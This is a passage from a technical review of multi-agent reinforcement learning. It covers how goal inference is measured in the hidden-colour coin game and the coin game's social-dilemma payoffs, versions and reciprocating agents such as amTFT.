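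In the standard version, the same agent always moved first. When Malenfant and Richards chose the first mover at random in each episode, the success rate fell almost to zero. They suggest that agents could no longer predict which of them would reach the key first when both were near it. The fixed order may have given the two agents stable roles, the kind of help the unlabelled pool in the door game was meant to rule out.

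## Measurements that show whether a goal has been inferred

Researchers have to measure goal inference separately from the score, because in any of these games an agent can do well without working out what its partner wants, or work it out and still play badly. For SOM, Raileanu and colleagues measured how often the goal estimate was right, how early it became right, and how the reward changed with the amount of inference. Later researchers looked for representations of goals inside the networks and tested agents by changing something during a game.

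### Return compared with the no-model and true-goal agents

The simplest measure places an agent's return on a scale between the returns of the no-model agent and the true-goal agent:

share of gap closed = (agent's return − no-model return) ÷ (true-goal return − no-model return)

The 2018 paper gives its coin-game rewards only as curves, so the numbers in this example are invented. If no-model agents average 10 points in the hidden-colour coin game, SOM agents 13 and true-goal agents 16, then SOM closes half of the gap between the no-model and true-goal averages.

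A high share can have causes other than inference. The SOM agents may have learned shorter routes, or their partner model may have made training smoother, as it did for Petran and Edelkamp's heatmap agents. Even an agent that infers goals well may have a share below 100%, because the true-goal agent knows its partner's colour before anyone has moved, and no observer could infer it that early.

The share also depends heavily on the no-model agent's return. If a larger network raised that return from 10 to 15, the share for the same SOM agents would be (13 − 15) ÷ (16 − 15), or −200%, even though they inferred their partners' goals as well as before. Something similar may have happened in the coin game, where Tacchetti and colleagues' ordinary agents far outscored the published SOM agents.

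### Accuracy and chance levels

Researchers know the secret goals, so they can check an agent's estimate directly. Raileanu and colleagues counted an inference as correct only if the estimate stayed right until the end of the game, to exclude games in which the agent guessed the right goal by chance and then changed its estimate. By this rule, trained SOM agents were right in about 60–80% of episodes across the three games.

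In the coin game, goal-inference accuracy levelled off at about 75% after roughly 2 million training epochs. At about the same time, SOM agents began to take more partner-colour coins than third-colour ones. This fits the idea that they were using the inferred goal, although many other skills also improve during training.

The rule that an estimate must stay correct until the end of the game counts every game in which the final estimate is correct, even if the estimate was wrong until the last step. Some of the estimates it counts will therefore have come too late to help.

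An agent that ignored its partner would also be right some of the time. In the coin game, if the two target colours always differ, it can exclude its own colour and guess between the other two. In the recipe game, only two recipes share an item with its own, so the chance is again one in two, provided that both agents never draw the same recipe. In the door game, the partner's number can be anything from one to five. A standard adjustment puts guessing at 0% and perfect accuracy at 100%:

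adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

| Game | Chance | If 60% are right | If 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-colour coin game | 1 in 2 | 20% | 60% |
| Recipe game | 1 in 2 | 20% | 60% |
| Door game | 1 in 5 | 50% | 75% |

An accuracy of 60% would therefore be modest for coins or recipes but good for doors. The coin game's 75% accuracy becomes 50% after adjusting for chance. These chance levels assume a guesser that uses the rules fully. SOM starts with equal weights on all the goals, including the agent's own, so if its estimate never improved on a random pick, it would be right only one time in three for coins and one in four for recipes.

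Accuracy also treats a goal that is barely ahead the same as one that is almost certain. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) instead tracks the probability assigned to the true goal. In its experiments with people, each of four possible goals started at 0.25, and the average probability of the true goal rose after each update, though each task had only two updates. This measure would be harder to interpret for SOM, whose weights may not behave like probabilities.

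### How early the estimate becomes right

An agent has to identify its partner's goal early enough to act on it. In 1,000 games with trained SOM agents, Raileanu and colleagues recorded the step at which the agent's estimate became and remained correct. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of the correct inferences came within the first five steps, while inference in the door game took longer.

That 80% covers only the games in which SOM eventually settled on the right goal. This happened in about 70–80% of games, so SOM settled on the right goal within five steps in about 56–64% of all games. A guesser that picked one of the two possible colours before each game and kept it would be right in 50% of games, and all of its correct guesses would also come within five steps. The timing result does make it unlikely that SOM's estimate changed at random, because such an estimate would almost never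 stay right from the fifth step to the end.

It is more informative to report accuracy at each stage over all games, next to a baseline that ignores the current moves. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, did this for simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 destinations. They compared three ways to predict the destination:

- **Habit only:** the places the walker had visited most often before.
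- **Bayesian calculation:** past visits, combined with the knowledge that walkers take nearly the shortest route.
- **Trained network:** past walks and the current path, with no built-in knowledge of how walkers choose a route.

| Share of path seen | Habit only | Bayesian calculation | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.3% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 12.3% | 34.8% | 36.3% |
| 60% | 12.3% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
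| 100% | 12.3% | 93.1% | 55.6% |

Predicting from habit alone is about three times as accurate as choosing at random among the 24 destinations, so comparing the network only with random guessing would overstate how much the current path contributes to its accuracy. Halfway along the path, even the Bayesian calculation is right only about a third of the time because the path so far fits several destinations, so the network's errors at that stage mostly reflect a lack of evidence. At the end of the path, the evidence is nearly conclusive, but the network fails to use much of it, partly because it averages over all the steps and so gives the last one less weight.

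Raileanu and colleagues report no such benchmark for the coin game, so it is unclear how many of SOM's wrong estimates came from poor inference and how many from partners whose moves revealed little about their goals.

### Changing the amount of inference

SOM's reward in the coin game rose by 6.9% when it made five updates per observed move instead of one, but by less than 0.45% between ten and twenty updates. Accuracy also generally rose with the number of updates.

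Comparing versions of the same agent that differ only in how far they adjust their estimate of the partner's goal gives better evidence that inference matters than comparing the agent with one that has no model of its partner. With one small update per move, the weights change slowly and the estimate lags behind the partner's behaviour.

The estimates may still be far from perfect even though the results level off after ten updates. More updates fit the goal more closely to what the agent's own policy would have done, so they can't correct an error that arises because the partner behaves differently. The percentages also don't measure the full benefit of the estimate, since even the version with one update makes some use of its partner's moves.

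### Predicting a move, representing a goal and using it

A network can predict a partner's moves without representing the partner's goal, and it can represent that goal without acting on it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish "literal" theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from "functional" theory of mind (adapting to them sensibly), and argue that neither implies the other. They found that many open language models predicted others well but adapted badly, even to very simple partners.

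In an early example from the coin game, action predictors got about half of their partner's moves right but failed to identify which coins to leave alone. Raileanu and colleagues did not examine the networks' internal representations, so the networks may not have represented the partner's colour, or may have represented it without using it.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between knowing a partner's task and acting on that knowledge in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a grid-world kitchen. Its agent, BayesBeliefAgent, uses a language model to choose its own tasks and a Bayesian calculation to estimate which task its partner is doing. Like SOM, it bases the likelihood of each observed move on how it would do that task itself. When the partner's action conflicts with a confident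 estimate, the agent stops and replans.

Goel and colleagues compared it with ProAgent, a language-model planner that doesn't revise its beliefs in this way. Among decisions where an agent had correctly identified its partner's task, they counted how often it still chose or continued a task that didn't complement the partner's. They call this the belief-action gap rate.

| Kitchen | Partner's task identified: BayesBeliefAgent | Partner's task identified: ProAgent | Gap rate: BayesBeliefAgent | Gap rate: ProAgent |
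|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Ring | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

In the open kitchen, the two agents identified what their partner was doing with almost equal accuracy, but ProAgent failed to act on this information twice as often as the other agent. A test of accuracy alone would have given them similar scores. A weakness of the gap rate is that people had to decide which tasks complement each other, so a reasonable choice they hadn't thought of would count as a failure.

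In one set of games in the open kitchen, Goel and colleagues also removed parts of the method. The average reward was 1,080 with no partner estimate, 1,190 when the planner received the estimate only as information, and 1,405 when the estimate was used only to decide when to interrupt. The full agent scored 1,533. Scores varied by more than 400 points in each condition, so the order is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps. The order suggests that a correct estimate helps an agent little if it keeps following an old plan.

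Training an agent to predict its partner can make it play worse with new partners. In *Into the Minds of the Chefs*, Ruhdorfer (2023) added prediction tasks to the training of Overcooked agents, such as predicting the partner's next action or next goal. Agents trained in self-play got better at the game but tended to do worse with other partners. In self-play the partner is a copy of the agent, so the agent can learn to predict its partner by learning to predict itself. When Ruhdorfer added the same tasks to methods that train with varied partners, performance improved on several tests.

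### Looking for a goal inside a network

SOM's estimate is easy to inspect because it is a separate list of numbers. In an ordinary network, any information about the partner's goal is spread over many internal values. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a simple model that predicts the goal from those values, without changing the network. If the probe succeeds on games left out of its training, the network contains information about the goal.

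Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, tested goal inference with three agents that have to cover three landmarks, one each. The landmarks are not assigned, so each agent has to judge where the others are heading. The researchers used probes to try to predict where every agent would finish.

The probes were suspiciously accurate at first because the agents had developed habits of going to particular landmarks. In one training run, one agent ended up at landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes, so a probe could predict its landmark almost perfectly by always answering "3". Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode to remove these habits.

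The probes identified another agent's final landmark 50–70% of the time from the network's first hidden layer, compared with 33% by chance. They were less accurate when given the network's raw input or its second hidden layer, so the first layer had evidently made the information easier to extract. The probes did no better than chance when given the actions the network chose.

The probes beat chance from the first time step, before the agents had moved enough to reveal much. Starting positions alone can reveal a lot, since an agent next to a landmark will probably cover it. The networks also had no memory, so they could use only the current positions and speeds. In the hidden-colour coin game, by contrast, the opening position gives no information about the partner's colour, so a probe that beat chance before the first move would suggest a mistake in the test.

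In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) found a pattern that is easier to interpret. Their Overcooked agents had memory and trained only on the shared reward. The partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, so the agents could infer a skill rather than a goal. Probes could not decode the partner's speeds from the agent's memory at the start of an episode, but they became more accurate as the agent watched its partner work.

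The information was clearest in agents that could tell the partner which job to do. Agents that trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't influence them stored much less, even less than agents that trained with only one partner. This suggests that networks learn to track what affects their decisions, as a partner's colour does in the coin game.

Shortcuts in the observations can also make probe results misleading. In many games, the direction a partner faces shows where it will step next. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* hides this direction from the part of the network that estimates the partner's state, so the estimate has to depend on other evidence.

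A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe found. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), language models repeatedly played a two-action game against an opponent with a fixed tendency towards each action. Llama 3.1 70B closed 34.4% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. The best reply to the tendency that a probe read from the model's internal values closed 96.2% of the remaining gap, so those values contained nearly all the information the model needed, but the model used it poorly.

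### Changing the estimate, the goal or the partner

A researcher can test whether an agent uses a goal estimate by changing the estimate and observing what the agent does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea to an agent that solves a single-player box-pushing puzzle, editing the agent's internal values to insert a different plan for its own movements. Edits based on trained probes succeeded 90–99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 28–34% for edits based on random probes. The random edits are a necessary control because any large disturbance may change what a network does.

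Similar edits worked less well on Sobotka and colleagues' language models. In about 70% of trials, pushing a model's internal values towards a different opponent moved its choices closer to those it would make against that opponent, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Doering and colleagues built their pedestrian model to allow such tests. It has one list of numbers for what a walker wants and another for which places the walker believes are open. It predicts the walker's destination from these lists and the current path. When they replaced the inferred wants halfway along a path, for example with those of someone looking for food, the predicted probability of matching destinations rose by 13 to 34 percentage points on average. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability. But the model only predicts where walkers will go, so the test doesn't show that an agent would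 act on such an estimate.

Replacing SOM's estimate, as suggested for the recipe game, would also work in the coin game. If an orange agent uses its estimate of its cyan partner's goal, setting that estimate to red should make it start collecting red coins. The pair should then play the game to the end. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one changed action alters the history that all later decisions depend on, so a test that stops at that action can miss the effect on the outcome.

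Giving the agent a false estimate tests whether it uses the estimate, but not whether the estimate came from the partner's moves. To test that, the researcher has to change the partner's goal. Suppose the partner switches from cyan to red halfway through a coin game. An agent that infers the goal from its partner's moves should change its estimate after a short delay. An agent that guessed cyan by luck would keep its estimate. An agent that counts missing coins would also keep it for a while, because more cyan coins than red ones are already gone. Each agent has only ten moves, so the switch would need to come early or the game would need to be longer.

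Mon-Williams and colleagues ran a comparable test with skills. After 300 of 600 steps, they replaced the agent's partner, which was fast at preparing ingredients, with one that was fast at serving. Soup production recovered, the agent gave its new partner mostly serving work, and its memory came to resemble that of an agent paired with a fast server from the start. These agents had trained with mid-game partner switches. A SOM agent that had always played with fixed goals might fail the test only because a switch was new to it.

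Another test is to pair a trained agent with unfamiliar partners. Matiisen and colleagues paired one with two "Sheldon" agents, each of which always goes to the same landmark, so the trained agent only had to notice which of the three landmarks was free. With its original partners, the team had covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. With the Sheldon agents, the agent that favoured landmark 3 succeeded in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 5% and 2% when landmark 1 or 2 was free. It had mostly learned to go to landmark 3, with little regard for what the others were doing. Agents from the shuffled training did about equally well with familiar and unfamiliar partners.

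### What moves cannot reveal

No method can distinguish two goals that lead to the same moves, such as reaching a cyan coin and reaching a red coin when both lie in the same direction. If the agent favors one of these goals, that preference comes from what it assumed beforehand.

A researcher, unlike a player, can change the board to tell the possible goals apart. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) recommends inferring what an agent intends by changing its environment and watching whether it adapts. One of its examples is CoinRun, a video game whose object is to collect a coin. Some trained agents seemed to be pursuing the coin, but when researchers moved the coin, those agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

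In the hidden-colour coin game, a cooperative partner's goal is harder to infer than a selfish partner's. Suppose a selfish partner takes a coin of its own colour 80% of the time and a coin of each other colour 10% of the time. If an orange agent considers cyan and red equally likely to be its partner's colour, seeing the partner take one cyan coin raises the probability it assigns to cyan from 0.50 to 0.89.

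Now suppose the partner has worked out that the observer wants orange. It takes its own colour 45% of the time, orange 45% and the remaining colour 10%. One cyan coin now raises the observer's belief that cyan is the partner's colour to only 0.82, and an orange coin leaves it at 0.50. As two agents get better at helping each other, their choices reveal less about their own colours, so inference accuracy could fall while the pair's play improves.

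How much a partner's actions reveal about its goal also depends on its training. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) describes a way to train agents to reveal or conceal their goals through their actions, without a model of the observer. The same observer would score higher with the revealing agents than with the concealing ones, so inference accuracy depends on both agents, not just the observer.

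Agents that train together can develop private signals. A cyan partner might always open with a step up and a red one with a pass, whatever the board looks like. The observer would identify the colour after one move and score well on accuracy and timing, but it would have learned a code that works only with that partner. SOM is partly protected from this because it interprets moves through its own policy, so it can decode such signals only if it uses the same code. Two agents that learn together could still develop a shared code.

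Cross-play can expose private signals, because a partner trained separately won't know them. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) includes kitchens where some information is hidden and one cook may have to learn the recipe from the other's actions. In one kitchen, ordinary agents averaged 172 in self-play and 36 in cross-play. In another, their scores fell from 154 to −55.

But agents can score low in cross-play without having a private code. Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. A numbered lamp then lights up, and Bob can always identify the animal from whether the number is odd or even, whichever button Alice chose. Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned about only the lamps that its own Alice used.

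The same problem explains most of the failures in the original Overcooked. Gessler and colleagues trained agents from a wider range of starting situations, still in self-play, and the gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 61 points to 8 in one kitchen and from 104 to 44 in another. This training helped less in most of their new kitchens. In one, the score had dropped from 154 in self-play to −55 in cross-play, and with the wider training it still dropped from 156 to −17. A fair cross-play test of goal inference in the coin game would likewise need agents that had practised on boards like those a stranger's play creates.

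Some agents can now play with strangers without large losses in score. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked language models to write policies as computer programs and improve them using only self-play. In the kitchen where ordinary agents had dropped from 172 to 36, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 in self-play and 196 with programs from separate runs. But in a kitchen where partners have to settle on a convention during the game, programs by Claude Opus 5 dropped from 209 to 120.

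Programs written in separate runs of one language model may use the same conventions because the runs share the model's training, although Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by different models were also compatible. They also read the code and found that some programs modelled how a partner would respond or formed conventions during play. A researcher can check directly in the code whether a program keeps an estimate of its partner and which decisions depend on that estimate.

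## The coin game as a social dilemma: rules, payoffs and versions

Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced the dilemma version of the coin game in 2017. In their version, both agents know each other's colour and all the payoffs. The agents share a 5×5 board, and each moves up, down, left or right at every step. The board holds at most one coin. When it is empty, a new coin appears with probability 0.1 per step, on a random square and in either agent's colour. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it moves onto, and if the coin was its partner's colour, the partner loses 2. During training, a game had a 0.2% chance of ending at each step, so it lasted 500 steps on average.

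A player that takes its partner's coin gains 1 point, and the partner loses 2. The pair therefore scores −1 in total from that coin, whereas it would have scored +1 if the partner had collected it.

### The payoffs for each pair of coins

A restrained agent takes only coins of its own colour, while a greedy agent takes every coin it can reach. In this example, one coin of each colour appears, and the agents are equally fast, so each wins half of the races for a coin they both want.

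- **Both restrained:** each agent collects its own coin and gets 1 point.
- **Both greedy:** each agent collects one coin on average, for 1 point. It also loses the race for its own colour half the time, which costs it ½ × 2 = 1 point. The result is 0.
- **Greedy against restrained:** the greedy agent always gets its own coin and gets its partner's half the time, for 1.5 points. The restrained agent gets 1 point half the time and loses 2 points the other half, for an average of −0.5.

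With the row player's payoff first, the game looks like this:

| | Partner restrained | Partner greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrained** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Greedy** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

An agent earns half a point more by being greedy, whatever its partner does, but two greedy agents get nothing. This makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating, since taking turns would average 0.5 points each.

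*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives a similar derivation, with payoffs of 0.5 for mutual restraint and 1.5 for greed against restraint. It seems to mix units, because 0.5 is per coin and 1.5 is per pair of coins. In the same unit, the payoff for greed against a restrained partner is one and a half times the payoff for mutual restraint, not three times.

### The payoffs that Lerer and Peysakhovich measured

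Lerer and Peysakhovich produced both kinds of agent through self-play. Agents that trained on their own rewards learned to take every coin, and agents that trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned to take only their own colour. The researchers then ran 1,000 games of fixed length for each pairing. They summarised the results in three measures, from which the four payoffs can be worked out:

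- **Score with a copy of itself:** this was 68 for restrained agents and 2 for greedy ones.
- **Safety:** this is an agent's score against a greedy partner, minus what a greedy agent would get against the same partner. It was −58 for the restrained agent, which must therefore have scored 2 − 58 = −56.
- **Incentive to cooperate:** this is what a restrained partner earns against the agent, minus what a greedy partner earns. It was −41 for the restrained agent, so a greedy partner must have earned 68 + 41 = 109.

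The full tournament results, in the paper's appendix, confirm these figures.

| | Partner restrained | Partner greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrained** | 68, 68 | −56, 109 |
| **Greedy** | 109, −56 | 2, 2 |

The theoretical payoffs can be multiplied by 68 to put them on the same scale as the measured ones. Each agent then gets 68 if both show restraint and 0 if both are greedy. If only one is greedy, it gets 102 and its partner gets −34. The measured payoffs rank in the same order, but the greedy agent did somewhat better against a restrained partner than expected from the theory, and the partner did much worse.

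The assumption of equal speed is probably wrong. A restrained agent never takes its partner's coins, so the greedy agent's 109 points equal the number of coins it collected. If the two colours were equally common, the two scores correspond to about 68 coins of each. The greedy agent took all 68 of its own and about 41 of its partner's, so it won about 60% of the coins they both wanted. Greedy agents had raced for coins throughout training, which restrained agents had never needed to do.

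### What is hidden, and what the own-colour rate measures

An agent in this game doesn't know its partner's strategy, or how that strategy will change if the partner is still learning. It can't infer much from the current board, which doesn't show who took which coins earlier. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that an agent needs some form of memory to reciprocate cooperation, although on a very small board the position of a new coin can reveal what just happened.

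*VS-Bench* (2025) tests models that read images as well as text. Its version of the coin game shows the payoffs beside the board, with a running count of each kind of pick-up. A model can therefore see that a player has been taking coins of the other player's colour, even if it has no memory of earlier moves.

The usual measure of cooperation is the own-colour rate, which for a pair of agents is tied directly to the score. Every coin earns the pair 1 point and every coin of the wrong colour costs it 2, so

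joint score = coins collected × (2 × own-colour rate − 1)

At a rate of 100%, each coin is worth one point to the pair, and at 50% the coins are worth nothing on average. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) report a rate of about 80% for pairs of agents trained with their method, LOLA. By this formula, such a pair earns 60% of what it would earn from the same number of coins if each agent took only coins of its own color.

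The rate measures behaviour and can't be used to test goal inference, because the game has no hidden goal to infer. It also depends on the partner. At equal speed, a greedy agent with a restrained partner collects two coins of its own colour for every one of its partner's, a rate of 67%. In the 2017 tournament, the greedy agent's rate in this pairing works out at about 62%. With a greedy partner, its rate would be about 50%. A rate of 60% could therefore come from an agent that holds back somewhat or from a completely greedy one whose partner leaves its coins alone, and we can distinguish the two only by looking at the partner's rate.

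The rate also doesn't show how many coins an agent collected. An agent that collects only two coins, both of its own colour, scores 100%. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), a study in which people played the game with trained agents, used it partly because it separates warmth, or how considerate a player is, from competence, or how quickly it reaches coins.

A high own-colour rate is also easy to mistake for reciprocity, meaning cooperation only with partners that cooperate too. Lerer and Peysakhovich's reciprocating agent, amTFT, takes only its own coins until its partner has gained too much by taking coins of amTFT's colour, and then plays greedily for a while.

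| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score with a restrained partner | Score with a greedy partner | What the greedy partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always restrained | 68 | 68 | −56 | 109 |
| amTFT | 63 | 69 | −14 | 32 |
| Always greedy | 2 | 109 | 2 | 2 |

amTFT and the restrained agent score almost the same with a cooperative partner. A greedy partner earns 109 points against the restrained agent but only 32 against amTFT, less than the 65 that a restrained partner earns against amTFT. Testing agents only with copies of themselves can't show whether they reciprocate or are restrained towards everyone.

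Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, use a more detailed measure that splits the own-colour rate by which kind of coin each player took last. A restrained agent would have a high rate in every case, while a reciprocating agent's rate would drop after its partner took a wrong coin. One of their trained agents chose its own colour for its first coin about 25% of the time if its partner had already taken a coin of the partner's own colour, and about 15% if neither player had taken any. So the agent responded to its partner's conduct, though it mostly took the wrong colour in both cases.

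### The versions

Later researchers kept the name and usually the payoffs but changed much else. In Foerster and colleagues' version, a new coin of random colour appears after an agent picks up the previous one. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same rules on a three-by-three board. For *D3C*, a method in which agents learn to share rewards, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) returned to the larger board but let coins of both colours appear at random throughout the game.

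Khan and colleagues included a two-coin version in their software library, pax, and Lee and colleagues also used it. The board's edges wrap around, so an agent that steps off one side comes back on the opposite side. The *JaxMARL* version has nearly the same rules. A dash in the table marks a detail that the main description of a version does not specify.

| Version | Board | Coins at once | Actions and length | If both agents reach a coin together |
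|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | 5 × 5 | At most one | 4 actions, 500 steps on average in training | – |
| LOLA's one-coin game | 3 × 3 | One, of random colour | 100 steps in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* | Both collect it |
| Gemp and colleagues | 5 × 5 | Varies | 500 steps | – |
| pax | 3 × 3, wrap-around | Two, one of each colour | 5 actions, 16 steps | Both collect it |
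| *VS-Bench* | 5 × 5 | Two, one of each colour | – | – |
| Coin-2 and Coin-4, for two and four agents, in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* | No wrap-around | – | – | The agent that moves first, in random order |

Melting Pot, the collection that includes Daycare, also has a game called "Coins", whose scores belong on a separate scale again.

The one-coin versions give agents an additional reason to be greedy, because a new coin appears only after someone takes the current one. An agent that leaves its partner's coin alone has to wait for the partner to collect it, and the game stalls if the partner never does. Taking the partner's coin makes the next one appear sooner.

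In the pax version, a new coin of the same colour replaces each one taken. An agent still loses 2 points when its partner takes its coin, but it has another to collect straight away. Greedy agents benefit mainly by walking less, because they can head for whichever of the two coins is closer. The payoffs for each pair of coins assume that a coin taken by one agent is gone for the other, so they apply only loosely to this version.

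### Which scores cannot be compared

Raw scores depend heavily on how fast coins appear and how long the game lasts. In the 2017 tournament, two restrained agents collected about 136 coins between them, for a score of about 68 each. With a 10% chance of a new coin per step, that many coins would take about 1,360 steps to appear. Unless Lerer and Peysakhovich changed the rate for testing, those games must have been far longer than the 500-step average used in training, and a score of 68 is too high to expect from 500 steps.

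On the pax board, a new coin is never more than two steps away, compared with up to eight on a five-by-five board without wrap-around. A restrained agent that always takes the shortest route would collect a coin about every 1.4 steps. Only 15 of the 16 steps earn rewards, so perfect cooperation earns each agent about 10 points, compared with 68 in the 2017 tournament. Papers that use the same version can still report scores in different units. Khan and colleagues report points per episode, while Lee and colleagues divide by the 15 rewarded steps.

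Smaller rules also affect results. Pax includes a fifth action, staying put. In reproduction tests by Lee and colleagues, a learning method called M-FOS earned more with five actions than in the four-action game its inventors had used.

The rule for ties changes the size of the payoffs. If two agents reach a blue coin at the same moment and both collect it, the red agent gets 1 point and the blue agent gets 1 − 2 = −1. If one of them is chosen at random to collect it, the average payoffs are 0.5 and −0.5. This difference may not affect learning much, since *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports very similar results when the agents split the coin equally, which gives the same average payoffs as a random choice. A rule that favours one agent matters more. LOLA's published code gave every tied coin to the red agent, so an agent's score depended partly on which colour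 it played.

Some versions change the payoffs as well:

- *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an agent 1 point for its own colour and 0.2 for the other, with no penalty for the partner. At equal speed, each pair of coins is worth 1 point to each of two restrained agents and 0.6 to each of two greedy ones. A greedy agent gets 1.1 points against a restrained partner, which gets 0.5. This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a mild one, because mutual greed costs the pair 40% of its score instead of all of it.
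- One version in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* adds the same amount to every reward. The dilemma survives, but a positive score no longer means that the players cooperated.
- The unequal penalties in *Fairness over Equality* make the same act of greed hurt one agent more than the other.
- *MEDIATE* (2024) includes a two-agent game with rescaled payoffs, to test whether its method depends on the size of the rewards.

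*MEDIATE* also has games for four and six agents, where the own-colour rate has to be read differently. If every agent has its own colour and all colours are equally common, agents that ignore colour have a rate of 25% with four players and about 17% with six. A rate of 50% would therefore show considerable restraint in a four-player game, although it would show none in a two-player game. Greed by all players also lowers payoffs further. If the owner of a stolen coin still loses 2 points, then for every four coins, one of each colour, each of four equally fast greedy agents collects one on average and loses its own three times out of four. Its average payoff is 1 − ¾ × 2 = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it would get if nobody moved.

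Within one version, a score is easiest to interpret when compared with the score of agents trained to maximise the pair's total. Gemp and colleagues use such agents as their upper benchmark. In the 2017 tournament, greedy pairs scored about 3% as much as restrained pairs, and amTFT pairs about 93%. These percentages are safer to compare between versions than raw points, but they don't correct for how strongly each version rewards greed.

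## Agents that try to sustain cooperation in the coin game

### Why naive learners take every coin

A naive learner improves its own return and ignores that its partner is learning too. In the dilemma coin game, two naive learners end up taking every coin they can reach, because each counts the point it gains from a partner's coin but not the 2 points the partner loses.

Taking a partner's coins would hurt the taker if the partner retaliated, but a partner that has just started training moves more or less at random and doesn't retaliate. At that stage, an agent that leaves its partner's coins alone earns less than one that takes them. Both agents therefore learn to be greedy, and after that, an agent that held back on its own would do even worse.

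Agents with memory can retaliate, but they don't necessarily learn to. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with agents that remembered the previous round and began as if both had just cooperated. These agents could have learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, but they cooperated reliably only when the temptation to defect was so small that cooperating was the better choice anyway.

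Lerer and Peysakhovich got the same result in the coin game when they ran the selfish training 100 times. The selfish agents in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* had a memory and trained for 50 million steps on larger boards. They quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to avoid their partner's coins, and their joint return stayed around zero.

### Rewarding agents for each other's gains

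The easiest way to get agents to cooperate is to train each one on the sum of both players' points, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did to produce their restrained agents.

In D3C, a method from Gemp and colleagues, each agent learns what fraction of its own reward to pass to the other, starting at 1%. It tries a small random change to that fraction for a while and shifts the other way if its return gets worse. Sharing doesn't change the total reward. If both agents pass on a fraction s, an agent that takes its partner's coin gets (1 − s) − 2s = 1 − 3s, which is negative when s is above one third.

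D3C agents came close to the return of agents trained on the sum of all agents' rewards, but their cooperation wasn't steady. In one training run, the agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins as their reward weights swung towards selfishness, and then recovered. Gemp and colleagues saw similar swings under various settings.

Khan and colleagues object that methods of this kind make it hard to separate the problem from the solution, because an agent rewarded for its partner's success no longer faces much of a dilemma. The objection matters less to a designer who controls both agents than to one who controls only one.

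People respond to the difference between selfish and prosocial agents. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* reports three studies in which 501 people played Coins with trained agents. The researchers built four agents by combining two settings. Each agent was either selfish or prosocial, depending on how its training weighed the partner's reward, and either steady or "trembling", meaning that a random process had a 0.5 probability of replacing each action the agent chose.

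In the first study, 101 people each played 12 one-minute games on an 11 × 11 board, for ten cents a point. They rated the prosocial agents as much warmer than the selfish ones and the steady agents as more competent than the trembling ones. They preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish agents. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the trembling one, presumably because its errors made it take fewer of their coins.

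In the third study, 301 people each played one game with an agent, then chose whether to play the next one with the same agent or alone. Ratings of warmth and competence predicted this choice better than the score did, so a designer can't rely on an agent's score alone to judge whether people will want to play with it again. None of the four agents was designed to reciprocate, so the studies don't show how people would react to an agent that punished them for taking its coins.

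### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

A prosocial agent is easy to exploit. In the 2017 tournament, a greedy agent scored 109 points while its restrained partner scored −56. Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted an agent that would cooperate without being easy to exploit. Their reciprocating agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), adapts tit-for-tat to games in which no single move counts as cooperating.

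The agent learns both the restrained and the greedy policy in advance. It then plays a single game with an unknown partner, as follows:

1. It starts with the restrained policy.
2. After each move by the partner, it compares that move with the one its own restrained policy would have made in the partner's place. If the moves differ, it simulates many continuations of the game from each, with both players showing restraint from then on.
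3. The difference in the partner's average reward is the partner's gain from deviating. The agent adds it to a running tally.
4. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent works out how many steps of greedy play would cost the partner more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1.
5. It plays greedily for that many steps, sets the tally back to zero and returns to restraint.

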